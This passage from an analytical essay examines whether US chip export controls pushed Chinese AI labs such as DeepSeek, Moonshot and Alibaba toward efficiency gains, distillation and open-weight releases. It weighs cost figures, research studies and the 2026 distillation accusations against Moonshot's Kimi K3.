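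The experts in each layer are spread across 64 chips in eight servers, so a token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. These transfers took about as long as the computation, so chips that waited for them would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe, which pairs up batches so that a chip computes on one while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek also reduced the traffic by sending each token to at most four servers. Each server received the token only once, then copied it between its chips over faster internal links. These methods required 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15%, to move data instead of doing arithmetic for the model.

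### The memory saved by latent attention

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in its previous model, saves memory mainly when the finished model is running. To write the next token, a model looks back at all the earlier ones, and for each of them it needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The chip stores these in a key-value cache so that it does not have to compute them again. V3 has 128 attention heads, which look back in parallel, and each head uses keys and values that are 128 numbers long. With ordinary attention, the cache would need

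2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

for each token in each layer. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that is about 4 megabytes per token.

Latent attention stores a compressed summary instead. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters a layer. The model computes

c = W<sub>down</sub> h, key = W<sub>K</sub> c, value = W<sub>V</sub> c

where c has only 512 numbers and the three W's are matrices that the model learns in training. Only c has to stay in memory, because the keys and values of all 128 heads can be recovered from it. The model stores another 64 numbers to keep track of the token's position, and all the heads share them. The cache now needs

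512 + 64 = 576 numbers

per token in each layer, or about 70 kilobytes over all 61 layers. This is 57 times less than ordinary attention would need. For a document of 100,000 tokens, the cache shrinks from 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of an H800, to 7 gigabytes.

DeepSeek's advantage over its competitors was smaller because they had already replaced ordinary attention. In Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, groups of attention heads share keys and values. Zhao and colleagues report that these models' caches take up 516 and 327 kilobytes per token, about seven and five times the size of V3's.

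### What the $5.6 million and the $294,000 cover

DeepSeek's cost figures drew as much attention as its models. DeepSeek calculated them by multiplying the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The second set of figures comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a model trained by trial and error to reason through a problem before answering.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
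|---|---|---|
| V3: main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, a preliminary version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

V3's total covers one successful training run. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and chip purchases. If an H800 cost $30,000, a round number for illustration, the cluster's chips would have cost about $61 million, or eleven times the published figure.

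R1's $294,000 training cost excludes the cost of V3's base model, on which DeepSeek built R1. Adding it brings the total to nearly $5.9 million. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a smaller model, because those used A100s and the figure covers only H800 hours.

The omitted research may well have cost more than the training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. So the $5.6 million can be compared with what another developer spent on a final run, but not with a company's whole budget. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as many operations as training OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, though it calls its o1 figure a speculative guess.

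### Serving more users with the same chips

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi chatbot, was short of computing power for inference and could not simply add chips. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system the company built in response to serve Kimi's users.

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and memory speed is the main limit. If one chip does both, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Mooncake assigns the two stages to separate groups of chips and sends the key-value cache between them.

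Mooncake also keeps old caches in the servers' ordinary memory and disk drives, much of which would otherwise go unused. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, as when a user asks a second question about a long document, it loads the stored cache and computes only the rest. In a sample of 23,608 real requests, prompts averaged 8,590 tokens and answers only 182, so most of the text was in the prompts, where reuse helps. With enough storage, about half of the blocks of prompt text were already in the cache.

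At busy times, Mooncake predicts whether there will be enough capacity to generate an answer after the model processes the prompt. If not, it rejects the request before using any chip time on it.

Qin and colleagues report that Kimi could handle 75% more requests under real workloads, which means the same requests would need 43% fewer chips. Their most quoted result, a gain of up to 525%, comes from simulated workloads with long texts, which suit the system best.

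Mooncake was a response to scarcity, but not necessarily to scarcity caused by the controls. The paper attributes the shortage to a generally limited supply of chips and Kimi's rapid growth, and American companies were also struggling to get H100s in 2024. Other researchers had already proposed separating the two stages. Still, the design suits a country with many H20s, which read memory quickly but do arithmetic slowly. An operator can use them to write answers and save its stronger chips for reading prompts.

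### Did the controls cause the gains?

Zhao and colleagues connect two of DeepSeek's decisions to the rules. Because the H800's links had been slowed to comply with the rules, DeepSeek's training avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the arithmetic of a single layer between chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. The paper also says that DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company installed just over 2,000. Only the first decision is an adaptation, since the second just reflects the shortage of chips.

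DualPipe is a less clear case, though commentators often treat it as a way around the H800's slow links. The controls led Nvidia to slow the links between chips inside a server, but DualPipe mainly hides delays on the network between servers. DeepSeek built that network with cards running at 400 gigabits per second, the same speed as those in Nvidia's own H100 servers. A developer with H100s would have met much the same problem if it had spread its experts over as many servers. The loss of precision in 8-bit sums also affects both chips, because the H800 and H100 belong to the same generation. Any developer would want to train on 8-bit numbers if it could do so without losing quality.

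Most of the ideas in V3 came from elsewhere. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 he listed for V3, and even that share may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. Tencent also used other companies' techniques for Hunyuan-Large, which Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, present as proof that export controls are futile. Tencent trained the model on H20s, using a number format from Google and a software library from Microsoft that spreads a model over many chips. Gupta and colleagues point out that American university labs, which cannot afford the best chips, economise in similar ways. This suggests that developers economise because they lack chips, whatever the cause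 of the shortage.

Barnett also casts doubt on the argument that a shortage of chips keeps developers from discovering better methods. He estimated that about half of the innovations he studied would have been possible on eight H100s, so he expects export controls to do little to slow the discovery of new methods in China. But he could count only published experiments, and the failed ones may have used far more computing power. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If current trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which a large Chinese company could still obtain but a small one could not.

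Another test is whether Chinese developers became more efficient than American ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. The result is an efficiency factor for each developer, which is how much further its compute goes than a typical small developer's. DeepSeek's factor was 2.3, while that of Microsoft, which had no shortage of chips, was 60.5.

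That comparison exaggerates Microsoft's lead in engineering. Microsoft trained many of its models, most of them small, on text written by larger models, and the method counts the benefit of that text as efficiency. A developer's factor is also an average over very different models. Even after allowing for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the range used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Still, if scarcity made developers much more efficient, DeepSeek should stand out in the comparison, but it doesn't.

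Scarcity could still have led Chinese researchers to put more effort into saving compute, even if it wasn't responsible for any particular idea. If DeepSeek had owned 20,000 H100s, its engineers might not have tuned V3 so closely to its hardware, even though nearly all of the techniques were available to them. Detecting this effect would require knowing how Chinese researchers as a group divided their time before and after the controls.

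### Counting papers on efficiency

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tried to measure this with preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to six topics:

- compressing models
- fine-tuning only a small part of a model
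- faster inference
- cheaper training
- using less memory
- running models on phones and other small devices

For each topic and each quarter, they counted the contributions of authors at Chinese and American institutions. If CN and US are the two counts, the figure they plot is

(CN − US) in that quarter − (CN − US) in the third quarter of 2022

The figure rose after the October 2022 controls, measured against the last full quarter before them. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a shift in China's relative research emphasis towards saving compute.

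But subtracting America's raw count from China's cannot distinguish a shift in emphasis from growth in Chinese research as a whole. Suppose that authors in each country make 2,000 contributions in the baseline quarter, and that 10% of them, or 200, concern memory. Later, China's total doubles to 4,000 and America's rises to 2,400, while memory's share stays at 10% in both countries. The counts are now 400 and 240, so the difference has risen from 0 to 160 although neither country has changed its emphasis. Jin and colleagues report that China's AI output did rise sharply relative to America's. They also count each author of a paper separately, so the difference grows if Chinese teams get larger.

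The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and researchers everywhere turned to large language models, which are expensive to run, giving them a reason to make the models cheaper. The data begin in 2022, so they cover only three quarters before the controls in which to look for an existing trend.

A better test would use shares, or check whether Chinese papers on efficiency grew faster than Chinese papers on other AI topics. Jin and colleagues use a similar comparison group in a separate analysis of software repositories, but not for the paper counts. One would expect these counts whether or not scarcity had redirected Chinese research.

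### Inventing, copying and distilling with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asked whether developers with so much less compute could compensate by inventing better methods, copying those of other developers, or training on the outputs of stronger models.

Scarcity may encourage invention, because developers with few chips have a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a company planning an enormous training run may prefer methods it trusts. But fewer chips also mean fewer experiments, as Heim argued, and experiments take up most of an AI developer's compute. Some innovations also save proportionally more in larger training runs, so companies with more chips benefit most from them. American companies can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers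 earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and finds that the difference is still roughly twofold after adjusting for living costs. The largest advances of the past decade, including the first reasoning models and the transformer design behind today's language models, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore thinks that companies with more compute are more likely to have the advantage in invention.

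Copying can be quick. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a somewhat less accurate version within seven months, using perhaps half as much compute. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1. But a developer that learns of a new method still has to work out the details and complete a training run, and by then the leaders have moved on. American companies can also copy the methods that Chinese ones publish. MiniMax spends heavily on experiments, which it would not have to do if it could get everything it needed by copying.

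Distillation is most promising for a follower, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from and can only distil its own models into smaller ones. Distillation saves compute by skipping some of the work that went into the original model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller open models using about 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training.

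Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, but calls the evidence patchy. One of its examples, the American open model Olmo 3, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of the reason. The saving can be far greater on a narrow test. Distilling R1 into Qwen models, for example, saved more than a hundredfold in initial training compute on a set of competition-level mathematics problems.

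Smaller distilled models retain less of this ability. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. Distilled Qwen models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other tasks. Learning to reason across many kinds of problem also seems to require a lot of trial-and-error training, which examples from another model cannot fully replace. And a leading developer can keep its best model to itself so that rivals cannot distil it.

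Epoch AI concludes that a tenfold gap in compute is probably too large for the three routes together to close, though it does not rule out a breakthrough. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute is still short by a factor of about 3.3.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic does not allow companies in China to use its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using them anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*.

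These numbers make the accusation much more serious for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax would have collected 130 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of a model's training considerably. DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion, less than it used to distil its own R1. That can hardly explain how DeepSeek trained a model as large as V3, although a small set of well-chosen examples can still be valuable.

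Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because the accused companies compete with it. It acknowledges that distillation is legitimate and widespread, and says leading developers routinely use it on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the dispute is over what separates fraud from standard practice. Anthropic responds that the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

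The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

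In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it said outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Quartz, 2026). A week later, Kratsios wrote in a post that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (The Next Web, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew about the distillation. Moonshot had not responded by 23 July, the day after his post (Park, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

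Anthropic opened Fable 5 to general use on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 came out. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's outputs only in the last stages of K3's training, when most of the work on a model of that size would normally be finished. Kratsios may be right that Moonshot distilled Fable, and this may have made K3 noticeably better, but it is unlikely to be the main reason Moonshot could build such a model.

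The evidence also doesn't establish that chip controls led these companies to distil. A follower with plenty of chips would also want to learn from a stronger model if it could get access. But the shortage makes the computation saved by distilling more valuable, and the chip rules do nothing to prevent distillation. When a Chinese developer trains on Claude's answers, it benefits from computation that Anthropic paid for on chips that never left American control. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration condemned covert distillation but defended open-weight development in the week of the K3 accusation.

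### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and in April 2026 it judged that the gap between the best Chinese and American models had not changed much over time. Individual releases give a rough idea of its size. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on many tests four months later. In July 2026, by Moonshot's own account, K3 still trailed Fable 5, so the lag on that comparison was more than five weeks. Moonshot has an incentive to make the gap look small.

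A lag of months may seem hard to reconcile with a tenfold gap in compute, but the two fit together if everyone is improving quickly. Suppose that a model's ability depends on effective compute, meaning the operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, and both increase theirs by a factor of G every year, then the follower reaches the leader's present level after

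log R / log G years

Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If the number of operations developers use also quadruples each year, an assumption chosen for illustration, G is 3 × 4 = 12. A tenfold gap is then a lag of 11 months. If distillation reduces the gap to a factor of 3.3, the lag falls to about six months.

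With these numbers, halving the follower's compute adds only about three months to the lag. How much that matters depends on the aim of the controls. The controls do little to keep China from eventually reaching a given capability, because general progress in methods soon reduces the number of chips needed to reach it. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute the major developers needed to reach one modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80% to 90% of a model's performance to the scale of its training compute, and a chip shortage is much harder to overcome there with better engineering.

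The lag stays constant only if the compute gap does too. American companies are now building data centres with millions of chips, and Epoch AI thinks the compute gap could widen in the near term. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, has said the distance between American and Chinese AI may already be growing. If the automated researchers that Heim described improve the leader's methods faster than the follower's, the lag will grow even if the compute gap stays the same.

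## Do Chinese labs release open weights because they lack chips to serve users?

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights (the model's parameters) by the 27th. This would make K3 an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and modify. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand was nearing the limits of its capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote, referring to its AI chips (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). It published the weights on 27 July, and other companies began to serve K3 on their own chips.

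These events suggest a reason so many Chinese developers publish their best models. They may have enough chips to train a model but too few to serve everyone who wants to use it. If so, open release is a response to the export controls, and it lets Chinese models run on chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy.

### Why a lab might give away what it cannot serve

Amit Kumar argued in The Hindu's *Behind China's AI gift, a constraint* at the end of July that China's openness was due as much to limited computing power as to a wish to look like a responsible AI power. He expected the openness to last until the limits ease. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, describes Kumar as treating compute for training as a stock and compute for serving as a flow, but rejects his conclusion.

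Training a model takes a fixed amount of computation, however many people later use it. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. The number of chips needed to serve a model grows with the number of users, and those chips are needed for as long as people keep using it. If one chip can serve 500 active users (an invented figure), a million users need 2,000 chips and a hundred million need 200,000. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a mass-market AI product needs ten to a hundred times as many chips for serving as for training.

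A lab with too few chips for its users loses less by publishing. Suppose that 10 million people would each pay $10 a month for a model. If the lab publishes the weights, competition from other hosts lowers the price to $8, and half of the customers prefer another host even when the lab has room for them. Before the cost of running the chips, the lab's monthly revenue is as follows:

| | Lab that can serve 10 million | Lab that can serve 1 million |
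|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weights closed | $100 million | $10 million |
| Publishes them | $40 million | $8 million |
| Publishes them and charges other hosts $0.50 per user | $42.5 million | $12.5 million |

Publishing costs the large lab $60 million a month and the small lab $2 million. The fee more than covers the small lab's cost.

The small lab in the example charges $10 and turns away nine customers out of ten, but it could raise its price instead. If a million customers would pay $30 each, the lab would earn $30 million by staying closed, and publishing would cost it $17.5 million even with the fee. A shortage therefore makes publishing cheap only for a lab that cannot charge what scarce access is worth, for instance because its competitors sell something similar for less. Many Chinese labs have been in roughly this position. Fortune (2026) reported that they give up profit margins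 to gain market share.

K3's licence has something like the fee in the example. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared it with the licence for Moonshot's earlier K2, which only required large commercial users to display the model's name. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to hosted models, and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected notes that almost every cloud platform exceeds this threshold, and predicts that Moonshot will get a share of their revenue. On the day of the release, seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so publishing the weights had not yet forced the price down.

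These terms suit a lab with more customers than chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, made a similar point in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, saying that publishing the weights lets a lab use computing capacity that others have paid for. But he thinks limited compute makes the strategy more attractive without fully explaining it.

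### Rationing in 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, Chinese developers were already short of computing power to serve users. Kuaishou, a video platform, limited how many people could try its video generator, Kling. Moonshot warned users of its chatbot that computing power might run short at peak hours, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance told corporate customers with heavy workloads to wait in line. *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) attributes these details to the technology publication The Information, and none of the companies confirmed them.

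The shortage of early 2026 was more severe. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) described how developers and cloud companies limited their services and raised prices. Its details on each company come from a digest that Caixin labels as AI-generated, so the exact figures may be less reliable than the overall picture:

- Zhipu AI cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level in January, raised prices in February and March, and gave subscribers refunds in April.
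- Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work over the Spring Festival holiday to free up computing power. In April, Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package, leaving a premium one that often sold out.
- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the same holiday to save chips. It also imposed quotas on heavy cloud users at times, as did Tencent and Baidu.
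- DeepSeek's service was down for nearly 12 hours in late March.

Caixin blames a surge in demand as well as a limited supply of chips. AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software, can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. In April, OpenRouter handled seven to eight times as many tokens per week as it had a year earlier.

American companies were short of compute too. On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting people use its coding subscription through outside agent tools because those tools consumed too many tokens. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, an analysis from July, attributed the high prices of the leading American models partly to a general lack of compute. Chinese labs would therefore probably have been short of chips in 2026 even without the controls, though less short, and the same applies to 2024, when chips were scarce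 everywhere.

The American labs instead responded to the shortage by charging high prices, and Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX's AI business at a markup. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the weights of its leading models, so a chip shortage alone is not enough to make a developer publish. It might be if the developer cannot rent more chips at any reasonable price, which may be true of some Chinese labs.

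Moonshot promised to release K3's weights before it ran out of capacity in July, so the shortage cannot have prompted the decision. This makes the launch weaker evidence than it first appears, although Moonshot had rationed its service before and could easily have foreseen another shortage. The launch does show that exclusive access is worth little to a lab that lacks chips. For eleven days Moonshot was the only company that could offer K3, and for most of that time it could not accept new subscribers.

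### Did developers turn to open models after each US measure?

Jin and colleagues, who also counted papers on efficiency, looked for a response to US policy in data from GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. Each project on GitHub has a repository. A developer who wants to use or change someone else's project can fork it, which means making a copy under their own account. Jin and colleagues counted the forks of each repository in the weeks around four events:

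- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022
- the first chip controls of 7 October 2022
- the tighter controls of 17 October 2023
- the further controls of 2 December 2024

Jin and colleagues compared activity after each event with the week before it. Across the four events, the average repository related to large language models gained 0.143 more forks per week from developers they associate with China, and 0.012 more from developers they associate with the United States. They also compared these changes with changes in other repositories, to account for any general rise in Chinese developers' activity on GitHub. The divergence was largest around the events that directly restricted chips. They interpret the results as consistent with a turn to open AI that developers can run themselves.

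But the study has no data on where the developers were. It infers their location from the hour of the fork, counting hours 0 to 17 as China and the rest as the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study does too, its China group covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. The two increases add up to 0.155 forks. If these were spread evenly over the day, the China group would receive 0.116 and the US group 0.039. The actual split is more lopsided, so the length of the two periods does not explain all of it, but a surge of interest in India or Europe would also be counted as Chinese.

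The baseline for October 2022 is also poor. China's National Day holiday runs from 1 to 7 October, so if the study counts back from the day of the rule, its baseline week falls almost entirely within the holiday. Chinese developers would have forked more repositories the following week even without the rule. The comparison with other repositories removes this effect only if the holiday reduced forks of both groups of repositories by the same amount.

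The comparison cannot correct for the release of new models, because these attract forks to language-model repositories in particular. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, 24 days after the last event. Zhipu's ChatGLM3 and the first models from 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, appeared within about three weeks of the October 2023 rule. The choice of events is also questionable. The CHIPS Act is mainly a subsidy for American chip plants, and it came only two months before the first controls. If the study covers five weeks before and after each event, some days in early September 2022 count as both after the Act and before the controls.

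Even perfect data on forks could not show why labs publish their models, because a Chinese programmer who forks Meta's Llama is using an open model rather than deciding to release one. At most, the study shows that demand for open models grew, which would give labs one more reason to release them. Testing whether labs release weights because they lack chips to serve users would require each lab's release dates and licences, and some measure of how much of its serving capacity was in use.

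### Alibaba, Meta and the idle data centres

Kotasthane and colleagues call the hypothesis a myth. They argue that if labs released weights because they lacked the chips to serve users, the labs with the fewest chips would release the most, and those with the most chips would sell access to closed models. They see the opposite in China, where Alibaba has the largest cloud business and releases more open models than anyone else. Smaller Chinese start-ups have often tried to keep their models closed before competition forced them to open up. They add that Meta released Llama's weights even though it faced no export controls and owned one of the world's largest chip clusters.

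They also deny that China is short of serving capacity. They cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies and argue that older or weaker chips are good enough for most inference. In their view, DeepSeek suspended new registrations in January 2025 because it had not planned for a sudden increase in users.

The claim about idle capacity is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026. Its main source is a study from June 2025, and by the time the Takshashila paper appeared in August 2026, the largest Chinese cloud companies had been rationing their services for months. The paper also mentions pressure on cloud companies to raise their prices, which is more typical of a shortage. Still, chips can sit idle during a shortage. The paper links the idle capacity to poor coordination between AI and energy planning, and some data centres may be in the wrong place or have the wrong equipment.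 K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a single copy would fill the memory of 20 H800s, before counting the memory needed to process text. Scattered older chips with slow links between them would run it poorly.

The argument from Alibaba also needs care, because even the company with the most chips can have too few for its customers, as Alibaba did in April. It is more informative that, according to Stratechery, Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best models earlier in 2026, in the same half-year as the shortage. Under the inference-scarcity hypothesis, rationing should have made it more willing to let others serve its models.

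Meta's example shows that a company can have good reasons to publish weights without being short of chips, though not that Moonshot or Zhipu would have done so without a shortage. Moonshot's own history is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. In 2024 the company was so short of capacity that it built Mooncake and warned its users about peak hours, but it kept its main model closed. If the shortage already existed then, something else must have changed by July 2025, when Moonshot published K2.

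### How Moonshot changed its mind

Kotasthane and colleagues quote two interviews in which Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, discussed open release. In March 2024 he expected closed models to win because they attract more talent and capital. He said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational and that "It's the laggards who might do that instead". In August 2025, a month after releasing K2, he described open release as partly a matter of belief and partly a business strategy. He did not think it helped improve the base model, but he thought it could bring in customers who build on the model, such as a start-up training a legal assistant on top of K2.

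He did not mention a shortage of chips in either passage. His 2024 theory predicts what his company did later if it had become one of the laggards by 2025. Interconnected reports that the first Kimi model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the next ones. That account can be reconciled with the crowded service of 2024, because a chatbot can be popular in China and unknown elsewhere. Practically no one in the United States had heard of Moonshot before programmers began using its later models. Between the first Kimi model and the later ones, DeepSeek released R1 and showed how much attention an open model could bring to a small Chinese company.

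New companies outside China also release open weights. Thinking Machines, an American start-up that can buy any chip it can afford, released its first model with open weights the day before Moonshot launched K3. A young company loses little by releasing its weights when few people would pay for a closed model from it, and it usually can't afford a large serving fleet either. Moonshot might therefore have been short of chips, and might have released its weights, even if Nvidia had been free to sell to China.

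### Reputation, rivals, cloud sales and the state

Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, gave reputation as a reason for releasing models openly in a 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earns respect. He also argued that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection because others catch up. Founders have an incentive to describe their motives generously, but the argument about temporary protection is commercial, and it is stronger for a company that is behind.

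Another motive is to weaken competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic fund research partly by charging for access to closed models, and a free model that is good enough for most purposes limits what they can charge. Stratechery doubts that this hurts them much. Whoever runs a free model still has to pay for the chips, and K3 reportedly uses so many more tokens per answer than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that its lower price per token may save nothing. The American labs can also cut their prices as more compute becomes available.

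Alibaba's most convincing motive for releasing open weights is cloud sales. Developers who build on Qwen need computers to run it, and Alibaba rents those out. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open source benefits the company by increasing demand for AI, and so for training and inference. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) also describes Qwen as a funnel into Alibaba Cloud. This explanation is nearly the opposite of the inference-scarcity hypothesis, because a cloud company gains from extra users only if it has capacity to rent to them. When its chips are fully booked, the publicity from open releases helps it less, and it can use access to its best model to choose which customers to keep. Alibaba's retreat from open weights in early 2026 is consistent with this.

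The Chinese government has also favoured openness since before the controls. Jin and colleagues trace the policy from a 2015 plan for the internet through the 14th Five-Year Plan of 2021, which promoted open-source communities, to instructions in 2025 to build a thriving open-source ecosystem. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, Ngor Luong describes China's approach as "not a second-best adaptation to semiconductor export controls, but a coherent doctrine". She argues that open models help spread AI through Chinese factories and logistics, which then produce data for improving it.

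But the existence of a doctrine does not show that it determined what any lab did. Moonshot kept its models closed for years after the Five-Year Plan praised openness, and Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the government was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the government increased its support for open models after seeing how well they were received abroad.

### How widely others run Chinese models

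Chinese open models have found users. A study cited by Kotasthane and colleagues found that the models' share of traffic on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models and prices, so we can infer little from this figure about the many people who use ChatGPT or another company's own app.

Alibaba's Qwen leads on Hugging Face, the main website for downloading models. It had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times that relays a report by Hugging Face. The Qwen team says others have built over 300,000 models on Qwen. Kotasthane and colleagues, writing a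 week earlier, put Qwen's downloads since its first release at just over 1 billion, so the two totals can hardly measure the same thing. Download counts also include automated downloads, so a company that fetches a model every time it starts a server may be counted many times.

Adoption looks more even in research. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates. US patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never mention Chinese open models. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use Chinese models more than they are willing to disclose in a legal document.

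How much this relieves China's chip shortage depends on where the models run. If another company in China hosts K3, it draws on the same limited national supply, so the country as a whole gains nothing. If an American cloud company hosts it, Chinese developers benefit from Nvidia's best chips without importing any. Those chips serve Moonshot's customers but help train its next model only indirectly, if Moonshot can shift some of its own chips from serving to research or buy more with the fees.

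Outside hosting also costs Moonshot revenue that it could spend on chips, as Heim's argument implies, though K3's licence may recover some of it. Sharma says Moonshot's own income from paid access has reportedly tripled since K3's release, though a much better model would have raised sales anyway. The licence also creates a new risk, because the US government could easily prohibit American hosts from signing contracts with a Chinese company. Previously, as Interconnected notes, hosts could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot, and it is unclear whether the government could legally stop them.

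### What would separate the explanations

Alibaba has repeatedly changed its mind about releasing the weights of its best models. After withholding them in early 2026, it announced in July that it would publish Qwen3.8-Max. Stratechery suspects that Xi's speech prompted the change. On 3 August, Alibaba said that the weights would follow within a week or so (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November, it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

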